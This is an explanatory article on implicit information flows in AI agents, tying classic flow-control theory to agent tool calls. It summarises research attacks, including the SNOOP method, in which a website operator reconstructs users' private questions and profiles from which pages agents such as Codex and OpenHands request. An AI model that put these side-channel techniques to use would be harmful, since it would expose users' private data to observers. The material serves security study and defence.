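# Implicit information flows through an AI agent's choice of actions

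## How can an agent reveal a secret without sending it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses which external function, or tool, to call next until a task is done. Tools can read email, search databases, fetch web pages and send messages. The model chooses each call after reading the results of earlier ones, so anything it has read can affect what the agent does next. Someone who watches the agent's actions may therefore learn about what it has read, even if the agent never copies a word of it into a message. Computer scientists call this leak an implicit information flow. They were studying it in ordinary programs by the 1970s, and most of the terms used to describe it in agents come from that work.

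### The agent loop and who can watch it

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop. An application gives the model a description of the available tools and a conversation history, which at first contains the developer's instructions and the user's task. The model produces either a final answer or a request to call a tool, which gives the tool's name and arguments. The model can't run the tool itself, so the application runs it, appends the result to the history and gives the longer history back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

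A run's trace is its sequence of tool calls and their arguments. Outsiders rarely see the whole trace. Costa and colleagues assume an adversary who can't see what goes into the model or comes out of it, but who can see the effects of certain calls. For example, a visit to a public website shows up in that site's analytics, while a search of a company's internal database stays inside the company. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who runs a website and sees only the requests that reach it.

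### A medical letter and four web pages

Suppose an assistant reads a confidential medical letter for its user. The letter names one of four conditions, A, B, C or D, which are equally likely as far as any outsider knows. The assistant then looks for useful material on a public health website, which has one page per condition, numbered 1 to 4. The observer is the website's operator, who knows how the assistant behaves and that a letter has arrived, but hasn't seen the letter.

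The assistant's behaviour could depend on the condition in at least four ways. Each row of the table describes a different assistant.

| What depends on the letter | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether it visits the site | no visit | opens front page | opens front page | opens front page |
| Which tool it uses | page viewer | page viewer | file downloader | file downloader |
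| How many requests it makes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Which page it requests | page 1 | page 2 | page 3 | page 4 |

The site's operator can learn about the condition from whether the assistant visits. This assistant can answer questions about A without looking anything up, so it visits the site only for the other three conditions. A visit therefore rules out A and raises the probability of each other condition from 1/4 to 1/3. If the assistant doesn't visit, the operator can infer that the letter named A.

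The assistant's choice of tool narrows the operator's candidates from four to two. C and D are long-term conditions, so for those the assistant downloads the site's general leaflet for the user to keep. For A and B, it only views the front page.

An assistant can reveal a secret through the number of requests it makes. If it opens the pages in numerical order and stops when it reaches the one it needs, three requests mean C.

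The assistant can reveal the answer through its choice of page. When it goes straight to the right page, that single request gives the operator the whole answer (two bits of information).

The assistant sends no word of the letter in any of these cases. A filter that searched the outgoing requests for the patient's name or the diagnosis would find nothing, because the assistant uses only addresses that the site publishes for everybody. If the site named its pages after the conditions instead of numbering them, and the assistant copied the name from the letter into the address, the request would contain part of the letter, which a filter could find.

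Existing agents do leak in roughly this way. Liang and colleagues studied four of them, including Codex and OpenHands. In one test, they gave the agent a web page with four references, one of which matched what it was looking for, and tried to identify that reference from the agent's subsequent requests. When each reference had its own address, 98.7% of trials produced a usable signal, and the researchers identified the right reference in 93.8% of those, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Their accuracy was 89.6% using only the presence or absence of requests, and 73.5% using the number of requests. They designed the page for this test and made the references easy to tell apart, so an ordinary health site that only kept its logs might do worse.

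### Explicit and implicit flows

The obvious way to leak the letter takes two lines:

```
letter = read_letter()
send(letter)
```

The assistant that requests a particular page does something more like this:

```
letter = read_letter()
if letter.condition == "A":
    open_page(1)
```

The `send` program has an explicit flow because it passes the secret value itself to the outside. In the `open_page` program, the flow is implicit because the secret determines whether an action happens, but the action carries no secret value. The dependence of `open_page(1)` on the test that determines whether it runs is called control dependence.

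The distinction between explicit and implicit flows goes back to Denning's 1976 paper, *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. An explicit flow comes from executing a statement that directly transfers information from one object to another. An implicit flow comes from "executing--or not executing" such a statement, when some other value determines whether it runs. Denning gives the example `if a = 0 then b := c`. Information flows explicitly from `c` to `b` only when `a` is 0, but it flows implicitly from `a` to `b` whether or not the assignment runs. Similarly, in the assistant's program, the number 1 flows explicitly to the website only if the letter names A, while the condition flows implicitly to the website whatever the letter names.

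Inspecting the argument more closely doesn't expose the leak. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, class ordinary constants as public because storing "99" in a variable puts no information there about any other object. That seems right, and it applies equally to the 1 in `open_page(1)`. The agent reveals the patient's secret by running this line at all.

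Unlike in the little program, nobody wrote the `if` in an agent. Costa and colleagues represent the model as a function that takes a conversation history and a list of tools and returns either a tool call or an answer. The branch is somewhere inside that function, so there is no line of code to point to. The agent's call still depends on the letter whenever a different letter would have produced a different call.

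### Labels, their ordering and their join

Each piece of data carries a label that determines where the system should let it flow. The simplest scheme has two labels, public (written L, for low) and secret (H, for high), with the ordering L ⊑ H. Information may stay at its own level or move up, but not down. Public data can therefore go into a secret file, but secret data can't go onto a public website.

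When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔. With only the labels L and H, the join is H if either input is H, and L otherwise. A summary that draws on both the medical letter and a public web page is therefore secret. Denning defends this rule on grounds of consistency. If a system allowed `c := a + b` but prohibited `c := a`, anyone could get around the prohibition by running the permitted statement with `b` set to 0. So the result's label has to be at least as high as the label of every input, and the join is the lowest label that satisfies this.

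The same scheme works with more than two labels. Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list the people allowed to read something, where the join is the intersection of the lists. If the patient and the doctor may read the letter, and the patient and a partner may read the calendar, then only the patient may read a note that draws on both. (A label can carry a second mark for how far to trust the data, with its own ordering and join. That mark matters once somebody is trying to manipulate the agent.)

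If the website counts as a public destination, the two-label rule forbids `send(letter)` because it would move H data to an L destination. `open_page(1)` is allowed, since the constant 1 is labeled L. A check based only on the labels of outgoing values therefore passes all four assistants in the table. Catching them also requires tracking how secret the decisions behind each call were. In ordinary programs, a program-counter label records this.

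### Noninterference

One can state directly what the observer must not be able to do, instead of tracking flows one at a time. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced this idea as noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. Formally, removing the first group's commands from any sequence of commands must leave the second group's outputs unchanged.

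For programs, researchers usually put this as a comparison of two runs. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, describe the usual proof method as showing that an attacker can't observe any difference between two executions that differ only in their confidential input. For an agent, write *trace(p, s)* for the trace that results from public inputs *p* and secret *s*, and *obs* for the part of a trace that the observer sees. The agent satisfies noninterference if

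> for all *p*, *s* and *s′*: obs(trace(*p*, *s*)) = obs(trace(*p*, *s′*)).

In the example, *p* covers the user's request, the tools and the contents of the website, and *s* is the letter. When the assistant goes straight to the matching page, the operator sees a request for page 1 if *s* = A and a request for page 2 if *s′* = B, so the equation fails. One such pair is enough to violate the condition. The assistant that switches between viewing and downloading behaves identically for A and B but differently for A and C, so it violates the condition too.

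An assistant that opened all four pages in the same order every time, and used only the relevant one, would satisfy the definition. So would one that never visited the site. Either could still save a different note in the user's private files for each condition, since the operator doesn't see those files and the equation constrains only what *obs* returns. The definition also doesn't distinguish between explicit and implicit flows, so sending the letter violates it for the same reason that choosing the page does.

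### Why silence can leak

The assistant in the earlier example skips the website when the letter names A, so the operator sees no request in that run but sees one when the letter names B. Because these observations differ, the assistant violates noninterference. The operator learns the most in the run where the assistant makes no visible call.

Denning and Denning have a two-statement program with the same property. Let `x` be either 0 or 1:

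```
y := 1
if x = 0 then y := 0
```

When the program finishes, `y` equals `x` in both cases. If `x` was 1, someone reading `y` learns that value because the conditional assignment never ran.

This is a problem for any defence that inspects calls as they happen, because the run for A has no call to inspect. The leak exists only because the agent would have made a visit for the other letters, and a log of this run doesn't show what it would have done. Sabelfeld and Myers point out more generally that confidentiality is a property of the set of all possible executions, so one can't establish it by looking at a single execution.

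However, an observer learns something from a missing request only if they were expecting one. A site operator with thousands of visitors, who doesn't know that this user has received a letter, can't infer anything from one missing visit. The definition of noninterference assumes a better-informed observer, who knows the program and its public inputs. That assumption is sometimes realistic. In the presence-or-absence test by Liang and colleagues, the agent had already been led to the attacker's page, so a missing request was informative. It was still ambiguous, and they list missed requests as the main source of noise in this channel.

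### Agents that behave randomly

Language models usually choose their output with some randomness, so two runs on the same letter can differ. Costa and colleagues avoid this problem in their formal analysis by assuming a deterministic model. Without that assumption, the equation above is too crude, because an agent could violate it by chance.

Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, discusses two replacements. Possibilistic noninterference requires that changing the secret not change which observations are possible, and probabilistic noninterference requires that it not change their probabilities. Smith shows that the possibilistic version is too weak with a program whose two threads write to the same public variable. One thread writes the secret, a number from 1 to 100, and the other writes a random number from the same range. A coin flip decides which goes first. Every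 number in the range is a possible final value whatever the secret is, so the program is possibilistically secure. But the final value is the secret with probability 101/200, and each other number with probability 1/200.

An agent could easily be in the same position. Suppose the assistant opens the matching page 70% of the time and each of the other three pages 10% of the time. Any letter can lead to any page, but a request for page 2 still raises the operator's probability for B from 25% to 70%. So for a randomised agent, the two sides of the equation should be probability distributions over what the observer sees.

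### Timing and packet size

The definition depends heavily on what *obs* includes. Sabelfeld and Myers list several ways a program can leak information besides through its outputs and control structure, including through its running time and power use. They conclude that whether a system protects confidential information depends on what attackers are assumed to be able to observe.

Most formal models leave out physical signals. Denning excluded channels such as a process's effect on system load, and Costa and colleagues excluded timing and network packet length. The reason is mostly practical, since ruling out such leaks requires reasoning about the hardware as well as the program. Smith gives a program, adapted from earlier work by Agat, whose two branches appear to do the same amount of work. On a real server, it took twice as long when the secret was 0 because of which data fit in the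 processor's cache.

Choices of action don't raise this difficulty. The trace records which tools the agent called, with what arguments, how many times and in what order, so a formal model of the agent can include these choices without modelling clocks or caches. An attacker also seems to learn more from them. In the four-reference test, Liang and colleagues recovered the right reference from request timing in 58.6% of the trials that gave a signal. The figure for the amount of data transferred was 62.4%, and only 41.5% of trials gave a signal at all. Both are well below the 93.8% they got from the choice of address. If the medical assistant sent its requests on a fixed schedule and padded them all to the same length, the operator could no longer learn anything from their timing or size, but could still read the page number.

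## How do ordinary programs get checked for implicit flows?

The text of a program contains all its branches, including those a particular run skips, so a compiler can look for implicit flows before the program runs. Denning and Denning published a method for this in 1977, and many tools still use some version of it. Other tools track labels while the program runs, which suits languages like JavaScript, where a running program can build new code. Run-time tools have trouble with skipped branches, and the usual remedy stops some harmless programs.

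### Checking a program before it runs

The programmer starts by giving every variable a fixed label. The checker then reads through the program, keeping a program-counter label (pc label) that records how secret the decisions leading to the current line are. In its modern form, the method has four rules:

1. The pc label starts at L.
2. On entry to a branch or loop, the pc label rises to the join of its old value and the label of the condition.
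3. An assignment `x := e` must satisfy pc ⊔ label(e) ⊑ label(x), where label(e) is the join of the labels of everything in `e`.
4. Where the branches rejoin, the pc label goes back to what it was before they split.

In the third rule, label(e) catches explicit flows and pc catches implicit ones.

In a five-line example program, `condition` holds the diagnosis from the medical letter and `note` is stored in the user's private files. Both variables carry the label H, and `page` and `count` carry L.

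```
1  page := 0
2  if condition = "A" then
3      note := 1
4      page := 1
5  count := 1
```

| Line | pc label | Label of expression | Join | Label of target | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | L | L | L | L | passes |
| 2 | L | H | H | none | pc label rises to H |
| 3 | H | L | H | H | passes |
| 4 | H | L | H | L | fails |
| 5 | L | L | L | L | passes |

The checker rejects the program because line 4 lets anyone who reads `page` afterwards tell whether the letter named A. Line 3 also depends on the diagnosis, but the checker allows it because `note` is as secret as `condition`. Line 5 passes because it runs whatever the result of the test on line 2, so an observer learns nothing from the fact that it ran.

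Denning and Denning got the same result without a pc label. Their checker finds the lowest label among the variables that a branch can assign to, and requires the condition's label to be no higher. In the example, the lower of the labels on `note` and `page` is L, and the condition's label is H, so the check fails. This was convenient for a compiler, which had to store only one label for the variables assigned in each branch.

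Output counts as an assignment to whatever receives it. The call `open_page(1)` in the medical example fails the check because it's in a secret branch and sends output to the website, an L destination. If a secret branch calls a procedure, Denning and Denning compare the condition's label with the labels of everything the procedure could write to, including anything it changes besides its results.

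They also noticed a leak that needs no branch. If an array `a` contains only zeros and the program runs `a[i] := 1`, anyone who can read the array can find `i` by looking for the 1. The array's label must therefore be at least as high as the index's. Requesting page number `i` from a website reveals `i` in a similar way.

### Why the checker rejects some safe programs

No checker can accept exactly the programs that don't leak. Denning and Denning show this with the statement `if f(x) halts then y := 0`. To decide whether information can actually flow from `x` to `y`, a checker would have to decide whether `f(x)` halts, which is impossible in general.

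Their checker looks instead at the flows written in the program's text, whether or not any run could produce them. It may therefore reject this line:

```
if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z
```

The assignment can never run, because `x` can't be both zero and nonzero. But if the policy forbids information from flowing from `z` to `y`, the checker still rejects the program. It would also reject a program that set `page` to 1 in both branches of a test on a secret, even though `page` would be 1 whatever the secret was.

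Denning and Denning prove that their checker certifies a program only if all the flows written in it are allowed. *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* later expressed this kind of check as typing rules and proved them sound against a standard account of how programs run. A compiler can then reject a leak the same way it rejects an attempt to add a number to a file.

### The branch that doesn't run

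A dynamic tracker attaches labels to values and updates them as the program runs. It could also use a pc label, in which case it would raise a variable's label to H whenever the program assigns to that variable inside a secret branch. The tracker checks a value's label before the program outputs that value to a public destination.

This isn't enough, as a standard example shows. Let `h` be a secret that is either 0 or 1, and let the other variables start with label L:

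```
1  t := 1
2  y := 1
3  if h = 1 then t := 0
4  if t = 1 then y := 0
5  output(y)
```

| After line | Run with h = 1 | Run with h = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | t = 1 (L), y = 1 (L) | t = 1 (L), y = 1 (L) |
| 3 | t = 0 (H), y = 1 (L) | t = 1 (L), y = 1 (L) |
| 4 | t = 0 (H), y = 1 (L) | t = 1 (L), y = 0 (L) |
| 5 | outputs 1 | outputs 0 |

The program outputs `h` in both runs, and `y` has the label L each time. When `h` is 1, the tracker raises the label of `t` on line 3, but the program skips the assignment on line 4, so nothing raises the label of `y`. When `h` is 0, the program skips the assignment on line 3, so `t` keeps the label L, and the tracker treats both the test on line 4 and the assignment to `y` as public.

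The program needs two conditionals to evade the tracker whether the secret is 0 or 1. Denning and Denning's two-statement program has only one, so the tracker would miss the leak when the secret is 1 but would stop anyone from publishing `y` when it is 0.

A static checker rejects the two-conditional program whatever label the programmer gives `t`. If `t` is L, line 3 fails because it assigns to a public variable in a secret branch. If `t` is H, line 4 fails for the same reason, since `y` is public.

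Repeating the trick for each bit of a longer secret would copy all of it. Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2014), in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*, warn that naively adding labels that can change during a run can open a high-bandwidth covert channel. Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, show that once labels can change, a purely dynamic tracker that misses no leaks must stop some programs that a static analysis would accept, whatever rule it uses to update labels.

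### Stopping at the write

The best-known fix is the no-sensitive-upgrade rule. Zdancewic proposed it in 2002, and Austin and Flanagan turned it into an efficient monitor in *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis* (2009). If the pc label is H and the program tries to assign to a variable currently labeled L, the monitor stops the program instead of raising the variable's label. In the two-conditional program, the run with `h` = 1 now stops at line 3 and outputs nothing, while the run with `h` = 0 still outputs 0.

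The rule is cheap because the monitor never has to analyse the skipped branch. However, it has to stop at a write that might cause trouble later, and often nothing would have come of it. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, give an example along these lines:

```
if 10 < location < 20 then y := "Home"
z := "You are at " + y
```

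Suppose the user's location is secret and `y` starts out public. When the location is 15, the monitor stops the program at the assignment to `y`, even though the program sends nothing to anybody. The program could have then shown the message to the user or discarded it. A monitor that raised the label of `y` instead would have let the program finish, and could still have blocked a later attempt to publish `z` in that run.

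Austin and Flanagan propose a less strict rule in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*. They call data partially leaked if it contains private information but is labeled private in some runs and public in others. The permissive-upgrade rule lets the program write such data and marks it, then stops the program if it later uses the data. This lets a program finish if it assigns to a scratch variable in a branch that depends on a secret and never reads that variable again. The rule still stops the location program, which uses `y` on the next line.

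A programmer can get the location program past the check by adding an instruction after the branch that raises the label of `y` to H, whether or not the assignment ran. The label then no longer depends on the location. To find the places that need such an instruction, Staicu and colleagues used a tool that ran a program repeatedly on tests. It added an instruction wherever the permissive rule would have stopped the program, and finished when no test led to a new one. This method can miss places that the tests never reach.

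### What a program reveals by not finishing

Under the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, an observer of the two-conditional program sees a 0 in one run and nothing in the other. So the secret still gets out, through the monitor's decision to stop. The guarantee that such monitors give is termination-insensitive noninterference, which compares only runs that finish:

> for all *p*, *s* and *s′*: if both runs finish, then obs(trace(*p*, *s*)) = obs(trace(*p*, *s′*)).

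Static checkers in Denning and Denning's style usually have this limitation too. The program `while h do skip` passes the check because its loop contains no assignments, but it runs forever if `h` is true and finishes at once if `h` is false. To prevent this leak, a checker would have to reject loops with secret conditions or prove that they always end, and either requirement would make the checker much harder to use.

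The traditional defence was that the leak is tiny. If a program produces its results only at the end, an observer of one run learns at most whether it finished, which is one bit. In 2008, Askarov, Hunt and colleagues showed in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* that this defence fails for programs that produce output along the way. Consider a program of this kind:

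```
for i = 0 to MAX do
    while i = secret do skip
    output(0)
```

If the secret is 3, the program prints three zeros and then hangs, so an observer can learn the secret by counting the zeros. The program passes the check because the inner loop only waits, and the pc label is back at L by the time the program reaches `output(0)`. Askarov and colleagues found that a program like this could reveal a 32-bit number in under six seconds.

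They also proved that an attacker can't do fundamentally better than this program, which tries every possible value in turn. The number of values doubles with each extra bit, so no program that meets the condition can reliably reveal a secret in time polynomial in the secret's length. At the speed of the 32-bit example, trying every 64-bit number would take about 800 years. If the secret is uniformly random, seeing a polynomial amount of output improves the attacker's chance of guessing it only negligibly.

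This is reassuring for an encryption key but doesn't help protect a diagnosis. The medical letter names one of four conditions, so trying every value takes at most four steps. The secrets an assistant reads in somebody's email also often have only a few likely values.

Denning and Denning had already found a related leak in 1977. Their program repeatedly adds a secret number `x` to a running total and writes the number of additions so far to a public file. Eventually the total gets too large to store and the program crashes. If the largest number it can store is 1,000 and the last count in the file is 20, then `x` must be 48, 49 or 50. Denning and Denning proposed disabling the traps for such errors unless the program states how to handle them, because the checker can then treat the error handler as another branch.

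### Restoring the pc label

Without the fourth rule, the pc label would stay at H after the first secret branch, and the program could never again write to anything public. Researchers call this kind of problem label creep, where labels keep rising until the system allows very little. It's worst in systems that give a whole process a single label, because everything the process does after reading a secret counts as secret.

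Restoring the pc label takes care of the part that comes from control flow, but the checker has to find where the branches rejoin. The branches of an ordinary `if` statement rejoin at the end of the statement. *Filament* (Ching, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses this in a Rust library. The programmer puts a secret branch inside a `pc_block!`, which raises the pc label at compile time. After the block, the label goes back down, and the program can write to public variables again. The library works with the standard Rust compiler, whereas most earlier tools of this kind needed a modified one.

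An earlier Rust library, Cocoon, has no pc label. It confines work on secrets to special blocks, and code in those blocks may call only functions that don't change anything outside themselves. This also prevents label creep, but it makes ordinary programming harder. For example, in a version of the game Battleship, the function that places a ship has to write to the player's grid. The write is harmless because the grid is secret, but Cocoon doesn't allow it, so the programmers had to wrap it in `unchecked_operation`, which turns the check off.

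Filament checks the individual write and allows it because the grid's label is high enough. Ching and colleagues used their library to rewrite Cocoon's four example applications and a mail program from another system, and removed 12 unnecessary overrides from the Cocoon versions. An overly strict rule can therefore make a program less secure, because programmers switch it off and may then miss a real leak.

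Finding where branches rejoin is harder in LLVM's intermediate language, which compilers translate C, C++ and Rust into. Its programs are blocks of instructions connected by jumps, with no closing brace to mark the end of a branch. A simple checker marks every block that can follow a secret branch as secret, so it rejects programs that do something public after the paths rejoin.

In *Type-Directed, Secure-by-Construction Enclave Partitioning for LLVM*, Nuzzo, Dodson and colleagues (2026) recover the missing structure from the graph of possible jumps. They look for a postdominator of the branch, a block that every path from the branch to the program's exit passes through. Suppose a test on a secret value leads to block 2 or block 3, and both then jump to block 4. The program reaches block 4 either way, so their type system can drop the secret mark there. If block 3 could also exit the program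 directly, reaching block 4 would reveal something about the test's result, so the mark would have to stay.

Denning and Denning had outlined the same idea for programs with `goto` statements, using the nearest such block. Nuzzo and colleagues build it into a type system and apply that system to real software, including the cryptographic library OpenSSL, which has about 426,000 instructions in this form. Only 0.03% of those instructions carry a private label directly, so it matters a lot whether the label spreads to the surrounding code.

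Restoring the pc label doesn't lower the labels of values. Anything the program computed from a secret, or assigned in a secret branch, is still labeled secret afterwards. Label creep can therefore occur even if the checker handles every branch correctly.

### Are the false alarms worth it?

In *Implicit Flows* (2008), King, Hicks and colleagues tested static checking on six pieces of security code written in ordinary Java: three login methods from an SSH server, which lets users log in to a computer remotely, and the RSA, MD5 and DES routines from a cryptographic library. They labeled passwords, keys and similar data as secret and the outputs as public, then ran a checker that used a pc label. They reviewed the alarms by hand and counted an alarm as false if it depended on a path that the program could never take.

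| Cause of alarm | Alarms | False | True |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit flows | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Implicit flows | 870 | 725 | 145 |

A tool that tracked only explicit flows would have raised no false alarms, but it would have found just 17 of the 162 real flows, and none in the login code. This is a strong argument for tracking implicit flows, at least in programs whose job is to make decisions about secrets. But somebody had to read every implicit alarm, and five out of six were false.

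Most of the false alarms came from the way Java handles errors. Almost any line of Java can throw an exception, for example because an object is missing or an array index is out of range. If this happens in a branch that depends on secret data and nothing catches the exception, the program crashes, and the crash reveals which branch it took. The checker has to raise an alarm unless it can prove the error is impossible. Five common kinds of unchecked exception, which Java doesn't require programmers to handle, produced 757 alarms, of which 706 were false. Flows that didn't involve exceptions produced 46 alarms, of which 14 were false.

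So the poor overall figure is due more to Java exceptions than to implicit flows in general. King and colleagues suggest that developers look first at explicit flows, then at implicit flows through ordinary branches, and finally at those through exceptions. They also looked at Civitas, a voting system written in a version of Java with built-in flow checking. Its roughly 13,000 lines contained 568 empty handlers for unexpected errors. In 429 of these, the programmers had named the exception `imposs` because they thought it couldn't happen.

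Not all of the 145 true alarms are serious, however. King and colleagues counted any violation of noninterference, without judging how much it mattered. In the DES code, the size of the encrypted output depended on the size of the secret input. Some of the login code revealed whether a username was valid, but only after the user had given the right password. A login system also has to reveal whether a password was correct, so some of its implicit flows are by design.

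Staicu and colleagues studied the same trade-off with a dynamic tracker. They took 56 JavaScript programs with known security problems, of which 46 were server programs or modules and 10 were browser scripts. They ran each one on inputs that triggered the problem and on other inputs, and compared what different trackers would have found. Their monitor counted violations without stopping at them.

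Tracking only explicit flows was enough to detect the problems in all the server-side programs, but not in browser scripts that identify a user's device or find out which sites the user has visited. For example, browsers draw links to visited pages differently, so a script can test a link's colour and then request an image whose address depends on the result. The medical assistant does something similar when it chooses a page. Tracking the branches that the program took was enough to catch all the problems in these browser scripts. None of the 56 problems required tracking skipped branches, and only five programs had any flows through skipped branches.

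The extra tracking had several costs:

- **More labels.** The researchers measured label creep as the share of all assignments that stored a value with a secret or untrusted label. This share was 45.4% lower, on average, when the tracker ignored implicit flows than when it followed the branches taken. Accounting for skipped branches as well made a difference of only 0.3%.
- **More work.** In the browser scripts, the average number of operations that the tracker had to process rose from 5,919 to 19,555 when it followed branches taken. In programs with code-injection problems, it hardly changed.
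- **More interruptions.** The no-sensitive-upgrade rule raised 5.46 times as many alarms as the permissive rule. Most of the permissive rule's alarms were false too, since they didn't correspond to any forbidden flow from a source to an output.

Explicit tracking did well partly because of the problems Staicu and colleagues chose. Most of the programs had integrity problems, in which untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation, such as a function that runs text as code. An attacker who can influence only whether that function runs can't choose what code it runs, so the implicit flow often doesn't matter. When the program handles a secret, however, whether the call happens may reveal what an observer wants to know. The browser scripts may also have been written to leak on purpose, which *Implicit flows in malicious and nonmalicious code* (2009) treats separately from honest mistakes.

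The finding about skipped branches is weaker than it looks, because the monitor could count such a flow only where testing had led the tool to insert an upgrade. In 54% of the programs, the tests covered both outcomes of every branch that depended on sensitive data. In the rest, the tests took some of these branches only one way, so the tool could have missed flows there.

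## How much can an observer learn from actions alone?

The number of outcomes an observer can tell apart limits how much they can learn from an action. Agents usually reveal less than this limit, because they make mistakes and because the observer could have guessed part of the secret anyway. In experiments, observers' results have ranged from recovering most of a user's question to doing barely better than guessing. Their success depends largely on whether they can choose the options the agent picks from.

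### The capacity of an action

A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an observer can distinguish k outcomes, one observation can carry at most log2 k bits. Liang and colleagues use this to work out the capacity of each kind of signal:

| What the observer sees | Capacity in bits | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a request arrives | 1 | visit or no visit |
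| Which of k options the agent picks | log2 k | 4 pages: 2 bits |
| How many requests it makes, from 1 to k | log2 k | 1 to 4 requests: 2 bits |
| The order in which it fetches m resources | log2 m! | 3 resources: 2.6 bits |
| Timing or size, sorted into b ranges | log2 b | 4 ranges: 2 bits |

Capacity grows fastest when the agent can choose the order of its actions. An agent can request ten pages in 3,628,800 orders, so the order could carry almost 22 bits, while a choice of one page out of ten carries 3.3. A single choice can also carry a lot of information if there are many options. One request to a website with a thousand pages can carry about 10 bits.

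### What the medical letter loses

To find out what an observer actually learns, one compares their uncertainty before and after they see the action. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy:

> H(S) = −Σ p(s) log2 p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability the observer assigns to each possible secret s. The leakage is the entropy before the observation minus the average entropy after it.

The letter names one of four equally likely conditions, so the website's operator starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. If the assistant skips the site only for A, a missing visit leaves the operator with no uncertainty, and a visit leaves log2 3 = 1.58 bits. Visits happen three quarters of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, and the leakage is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. The leakage would reach the maximum of 1 bit only if visits and non-visits were equally likely.

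The randomised assistant from earlier opens the right page 70% of the time and each wrong page 10% of the time. After any request, the entropy left is

> −0.7 log2 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log2 0.1 = 1.36 bits

so the leakage is 0.64 bits.

| Assistant | Capacity | Leakage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits only for B, C and D | 1 | 0.81 |
| Views for A and B, downloads for C and D | 1 | 1 |
| Makes one to four requests | 2 | 2 |
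| Opens the right page every time | 2 | 2 |
| Opens the right page 70% of the time | 2 | 0.64 |

Leakage also depends on what the observer already believed. If 85% of such letters named A and 5% named each of the others, the operator would start with only 0.85 bits of uncertainty, and even the perfect assistant couldn't leak more than that per patient on average. It would leak only 0.23 bits about a patient with A, since the operator expected A anyway, but 4.3 bits about a patient with C.

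### How repeated choices add up

The capacities of separate choices add up, so ten choices among four options can carry 20 bits, enough to single out one possibility in about a million. They carry that much only if each choice depends on something new about the secret. The letter contains only two bits, so once the operator is sure of the condition, further requests for the same page give the operator no new information.

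If the agent makes mistakes, repetition helps the observer correct them. Suppose the 70% assistant visits twice and its errors are independent. If it requests page 2 both times, the probability of B is

> 0.7² / (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²) = 94%

A third request for page 2 would raise the probability to 99%. In 48% of cases the first two requests disagree, leaving the operator with two main candidates at 44% each. Averaged over all cases, two visits leak 1.05 bits, compared with 0.64 for one. The second visit adds less than the first because it partly repeats what the first revealed. If the assistant had misread the letter, it would probably make the same mistake both times, and the second visit would add very little.

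### Six signals, measured

In the four-reference test, Liang and colleagues measured how reliably each signal revealed which reference the agent needed. The last column below shows the result of applying the entropy calculation to their accuracy figures, assuming wrong answers are spread evenly across the other three references.

| Signal | Trials with a signal | Correct when there was one | Requests per trial | Bits learned, roughly |
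| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice | 98.7% | 93.8% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Presence | 95.8% | 89.6% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Count | 90.2% | 73.5% | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Order | 94.1% | 67.9% | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Size | 41.5% | 62.4% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Timing | 87.3% | 58.6% | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Order had the highest capacity in this test, 2.6 bits for three resources, but the observer learned only about 0.6 bits from it. Agents often fetch pages in parallel or in an unexpected order, which scrambles the signal. Presence did well partly because the researchers used two rounds for it, one for each bit.

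Giving the agent more options can reduce what the observer learns. When the researchers increased the number of options from 4 to 16, the accuracy of the choice signal fell from 93.8% to 50%. The capacity doubled from 2 bits to 4, but by the same calculation the information that got through fell from about 1.6 bits to 1.0. The observer would learn more than this if the agent's wrong picks tended to be close to the right one. With options that overlapped in meaning, accuracy fell from 62% to 13%.

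Narrowing the secret down in stages worked better. With four levels of detail, this gave the right answer 49% of the time, compared with 14% for a single choice at the finest level. But if every stage had been as reliable as the original test, all four would have been right 77% of the time. So the finer distinctions were probably harder for the agent to make, or at least harder to read from its choices.

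### Recovering whole questions and user profiles

Liang and colleagues then built a full attack, SNOOP, which uses a series of the agent's choices to piece together what the user wants. They tested it on two general-purpose agents, Codex and OpenHands, and two research agents, IterResearch and Open Deep Research. They ran each agent with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, for a total of 12 combinations.

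The secrets came from two datasets. One was 500 questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, on 27 topics including debt, immigration and mental health. The other was 378 turns of dialogue from TREC iKAT, a research collection of conversations with 26 personas whose personal details are recorded.

The researchers scored the reconstructed questions by comparing their concepts with those in the originals, giving half credit for a closely related concept. For profiles, they compared personal facts. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (how much of what the attacker recovered was right) and recall (how much of the truth the attacker recovered). A perfect score is 1.

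| Agent | StackExchange trials with usable choices | StackExchange question F1 | Dialogue question F1 | Profile F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 92% | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| OpenHands | 100% | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| IterResearch | 97% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Open Deep Research | 88% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Average | 94% | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The attack took an average of 6.5 probes per StackExchange question and 5.9 per dialogue turn. If every probe had offered four options, 6.5 probes could have carried at most 13 bits. That's far too little to spell out a question, but the concepts in a question tend to occur together, and a language model can infer a lot from the subject.

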